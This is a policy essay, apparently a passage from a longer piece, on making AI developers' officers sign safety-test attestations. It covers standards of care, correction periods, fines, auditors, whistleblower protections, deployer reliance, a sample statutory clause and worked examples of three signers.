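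A duty to report tests and results gives investigators specific claims to check against a company's records. But a company can mislead readers by reporting only its most reassuring tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking harmless in any one test. If a company runs five independent tests, there is a 67% chance that at least one will look reassuring, and the company can truthfully report only that one. The duty should therefore cover every test of a given risk, including those the company abandoned, though the most sensitive details could go to the regulator alone.

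Anthropic suggests that readers of a public risk report should reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to all the company's information. This standard would also be useful for attestations, because a statement would fail it if every sentence were accurate but the whole was misleading.

### How careful must the signer be?

ARI proposes penalizing knowingly false statements in the reports developers file about automating their own research. Anthropic proposes banning "intentionally false or materially misleading statements", which leaves unclear whether a careless but misleading statement would break the rule. Legislators should settle this in the text and avoid rewarding executives for not asking questions.

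Experience under the 1938 version of Rule 11 supports an objective standard, because judges hardly ever penalized anyone when they had to find a wilful violation. But the 1983 amendment made the standard objective and sanctions mandatory at the same time, so its results cannot show how much the standard alone achieved.

An objective standard leaves signers uncertain about what it requires when experts disagree about how much testing is enough. A regulator can reduce that uncertainty by publishing a short list of checks that need no new science. For example, the signer could confirm that the testers used the version the company plans to release, read the list of results, and ask the head of testing about unresolved concerns. Broader definitions may take years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable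 incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

### Room for honest doubt

Since 1993, Rule 11 has let signers label a factual claim as awaiting evidence. An AI rule could allow a similar label, but it should count only if the developer explains what it did not test, why, and when it expects to know more. Readers learn far more from "We did not test the model with specialist biology software and will do so by March 1" than from a general warning, and the regulator gets a date to check.

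Developers will also be more candid if they cannot be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, as ARI has proposed. But disclosing a serious gap should not excuse a developer that does nothing about it. Federal judges split almost evenly in 1995 over whether to keep Rule 11's provision for labelled claims, so experience in court does not settle how generous an AI rule should be.

### When a mistake cannot be withdrawn

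Rule 11's 21-day correction period proved popular with judges and lawyers, and it suits court filings because withdrawing a claim ends most of the harm. But someone may have used a released AI model to help carry out an attack before the developer corrects its safety report. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and correcting the report won't remove those copies.

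The best time to find such an error is before release. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A law could go further and require a new signature before the weights are released.

Recent proposals differ in the chance they give developers to correct problems. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, an earlier Anthropic plan gave companies 30 days to fix a violation before penalties applied. The enforcement provisions in Anthropic's 2026 framework include no such period. ARI would protect developers that find and correct their own filing errors in good faith. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency-order rules, the government must normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before provisionally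 restricting a model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, it can skip both if the danger is too imminent.

Legislators could combine several limits:

- Anyone who knew that the statement was false gets no protection.
- The developer must notify the regulator within days, so it cannot quietly edit a web page.
- The developer must report the error before anyone else raises it. A company that never checks will find few errors to report, so it gains little from this protection.
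- The developer must deal with the danger as well as the text, for example by restricting the model until it adds the missing safeguards. Rewriting the framework to match what the company did should not count.
- People harmed by the model can still sue. ARI and Anthropic both oppose treating compliance as immunity, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harm.

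A developer that cares only about money will report its own error only if silence would cost more. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone else will discover the error, and the fine is $1 million. Silence costs an average of $50,000, so the developer would rather stay silent than report the error and pay a reduced fine of $200,000. But once the developer has found the error, it knows its statement is false. If the fine for a knowing falsehood is $10 million, silence costs an average of $500,000 and reporting is cheaper. The law can therefore charge a reduced fine for a reported error that caused harm, as long as it treats silence after discovery as a knowing falsehood.

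### Who brings the case, and who gets the money?

Fee awards under Rule 11 encouraged weak accusations, while the SEC seldom acted on an executive's false certification alone. A middle course for AI attestation would let anyone complain to a regulator, require the regulator to answer in writing within 60 days, and pay the complainant nothing. The lack of payment would discourage accusations made for profit, but an understaffed regulator might reject most complaints without investigating them.

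Random inspections would help because they do not depend on complaints. Suppose a regulator asks for the records behind one statement in five and fines every company that did not check $1 million. A company that skips a $100,000 check then faces an expected fine of $200,000, so checking is cheaper.

Making fines mandatory would probably add little. Judges seem to have avoided finding violations under the 1983 rule, and many later ignored the mandatory review in securities cases. A law could make correction compulsory but leave the fine to the regulator or a court.

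The maximum fine matters more. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 1% fine would be $200 million, which its executives could hardly treat as a routine expense. But if fines for careless errors are too large, careful companies may publish as little as the law allows.

### The officer and the company

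ARI and Anthropic both want each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, but neither plan sets a penalty for that officer. One compromise in the debate over executives' liability is to fine the company for carelessness and the officer only for statements the officer knows are false. The officer then has less reason to demand defensive paperwork from subordinates, and the company still has a reason to make sure someone checks what the officer attests.

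The law should require the signer to be someone who can delay the release, so that companies don't choose a scapegoat. This recommendation is based on judgment rather than research.

### Records and whistleblowers

Good records reduce hindsight bias by showing what people knew before an accident. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. ARI would penalize a developer for failing to keep required records as well as for lying in its reports on automated research. Without such a penalty, a careless company might face less legal risk by keeping no records. It is also easier to prove that a test log is missing than to prove an executive's state of mind.

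The required records should include the model version, the test settings, all the results and any written objections from the testers. An investigator who only retests the model may learn that it is dangerous, but not whether the developer ran the tests it described. ARI would therefore combine government testing with inspections of how each company works.

Employees may know about problems that are missing from the records. Anthropic would require anonymous internal channels for employees and contractors, ban retaliation against people who report to the government in good faith, and forbid contracts that restrict such reports. OpenAI would protect employees who report credible concerns about severe risks, safety failures or violations of law. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's plan never defines "severe risk", so some employees would have to guess whether the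 law protected them. An attestation law could avoid much of this problem by protecting anyone who reports in good faith that a signed statement is false, whether or not the error is dangerous.

A written policy does not prove that a reporting channel works. AIWI, which works on protections for AI whistleblowers, wants companies to track how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation follows and how satisfied the whistleblowers are. But a low number of reports can mean either that a company has few problems or that its employees are afraid to speak.

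### Does an auditor's signature replace the developer's?

Outside audits now have wide support. OpenAI proposes an annual audit of each large developer's compliance, internal controls and governance. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits.

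Members of Congress disagree about who should do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. The MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations, while a draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike the original FRONTIER Act, none of the three would override stronger state laws.

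An audit can lead to more missed errors if the developer checks less carefully because it expects the auditor to find its mistakes. Suppose a developer's own checks catch 80% of errors and an auditor catches half of the rest. Together they miss 10%. If the developer catches only 50% because it is relying on the auditor, they miss 25%, more than the 20% the developer would have missed without an audit.

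The two signatures work best when they cover different things. The developer should vouch for the facts before release, and the auditor should later certify whether the records support them. The developer should not be able to cite the upcoming audit as part of its own inquiry. Judging whether the safeguards are good enough is a third task, which the FRONTIER Act gives to a separate organization. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* presents this division as a strength of the bill. ARI would let private verifiers check compliance but would always leave the judgment about safeguards to the government.

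Anthropic's proposed evaluator would do part of the work that opposing lawyers do under Rule 11. It would see the unredacted risk report, question the developer, and state in a published review whether it disagrees with any key claim. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

The evaluator's independence still depends on who chooses and pays it. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers approve products that do not meet the requirements. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and randomly assigning the best ones to developers. ARI would send fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a verifier's income from any one developer, and rotate verifiers. Once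 enough verifiers exist, the developer would choose one for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. Any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

Verifiers also need to face a penalty for approving models they shouldn't. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier would lose its license if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception rewards useful warnings, but it may also tempt verifiers to protect themselves by warning about everything.

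The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private assessment system will be ready soon, because many of the testing methods and certified assessors it would need do not yet exist. It suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. Until someone can do these assessments reliably, the law should not let an auditor's signature replace the developer's.

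### What can deployers rely on?

An employer that buys AI software to screen job applicants cannot repeat the developer's tests, and the developer cannot see how the employer uses the software. If each can rely on the other, the employer can blame the developer by citing its assurances, and the developer can blame the employer by citing its warning that customers must do their own testing.

A law can prevent this by making each company responsible for the facts it can check. The developer would attest to the version it tested, the uses and groups its tests covered, and the known limits. The deployer would attest that it used that version within those limits, checked the results on its own applicants, and investigated complaints. The developer cannot do the deployer's checks in advance because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology notes, how people will use an AI system in different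 settings is hard to predict.

Suppose the employer uses the software on applications written in Spanish. If the developer falsely stated that it had tested the software in Spanish, the developer is responsible. If the developer stated that it had tested only in English, the employer is responsible. If the developer did not mention languages, the employer has no statement to rely on, so it must ask the developer, run its own test or not use the software for Spanish.

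A deployer should also no longer be able to rely on the statement once it has reason to doubt it. A draft trucking amendment from the House Transportation Committee would punish anyone who submits or uses a certification they know to be false. A similar rule for AI would catch a deployer that knew its supplier was lying, but not one that ignored obvious warning signs. An objective "reason to doubt" standard would cover both.

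After the sale, a developer that corrects a statement should tell its customers, and a deployer that finds a serious error should tell the developer. When the developer replaces the model with a new version, the old statement should no longer protect anyone who uses that version.

The deployer's duties should depend on its resources. A large bank can reasonably do more than a small clinic, which could read the developer's statement, keep to the uses it covers and record problems. If the clinic had to audit the model, it would probably give up the software or sign a form it did not understand.

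### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration of how these choices could fit together. The time limits and amounts are arbitrary.

> 1. Before a large developer releases a model or its weights, an officer with authority to delay the release must sign a public statement. The statement must identify the version tested, list every test of catastrophic risk with its result, and describe any important gap. The developer may give dangerous details only to the regulator.
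> 2. By signing, the officer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the statement is accurate and not misleading. The officer may label a claim as uncertain if the statement explains why and when the developer expects to know more.
> 3. The developer must keep the supporting records for five years.
> 4. A developer that learns of an error must notify the regulator within three days, correct the statement within 21 days, and limit any danger the error concealed. If it does all this and reported the error before anyone else raised it, it pays no fine, except that the regulator may impose a reduced fine if the error contributed to serious harm or the model's weights are public.
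> 5. The regulator may fine a developer up to 1% of annual revenue for failing to make a reasonable inquiry or keep records. For a knowing falsehood, including a known error left uncorrected, it may fine the developer up to 10% and the responsible officer up to $1 million. Paragraph 4 does not protect knowing falsehoods. All fines go to the public treasury.
> 6. A deployer may rely on the statement for facts that only the developer can check, unless it has reason to doubt them. The deployer remains responsible for its own use of the model.

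### Three signers

Suppose Ames, Boyd and Cruz are officers at three different developers, each with annual revenue of $2 billion. Each officer signs a statement that their company's released model gave no dangerous answers to 5,000 questions about biological weapons. All three statements are false.

Ames never asked which version the testers had used, and it was an earlier one. Her company can be fined up to $20 million, but she pays nothing because she did not know. If the company finds the mistake itself, reports it first and restricts the model while it repeats the tests, it pays no fine, unless someone has already suffered serious harm or the weights are public. If a researcher points out the mistake first, the company loses that protection, although the regulator may still take a quick correction into account.

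Boyd checked carefully, but his statement was still wrong. His company used software to grade the answers, and it misgraded one in a hundred. Before he signed, his staff compared a random sample of 200 grades with experts' grades and found no errors. A sample of that size would miss the problem about 13% of the time. Boyd also confirmed the version, read the results and described the grading method in the statement. His company probably owes nothing. But the regulator could argue that the company should have checked 500 grades, which would have cut the chance of missing the problem to less than 1%, so even a careful signer faces some uncertainty. Once the company learns of the error, it must report and correct it. If it stays silent, it commits a knowing falsehood.

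Cruz knew that the released model gave dangerous answers because a tester had told him, but he left them out of the statement. The company can be fined up to $200 million and Cruz up to $1 million, even if they correct the statement the next day. The regulator still has to prove what Cruz knew, probably from the tester's message or testimony. If the company has deleted the test log, the regulator can fine it up to $20 million for the missing records without proving that Cruz lied. But if the tester stays silent and no message survives, Cruz may escape a personal fine.
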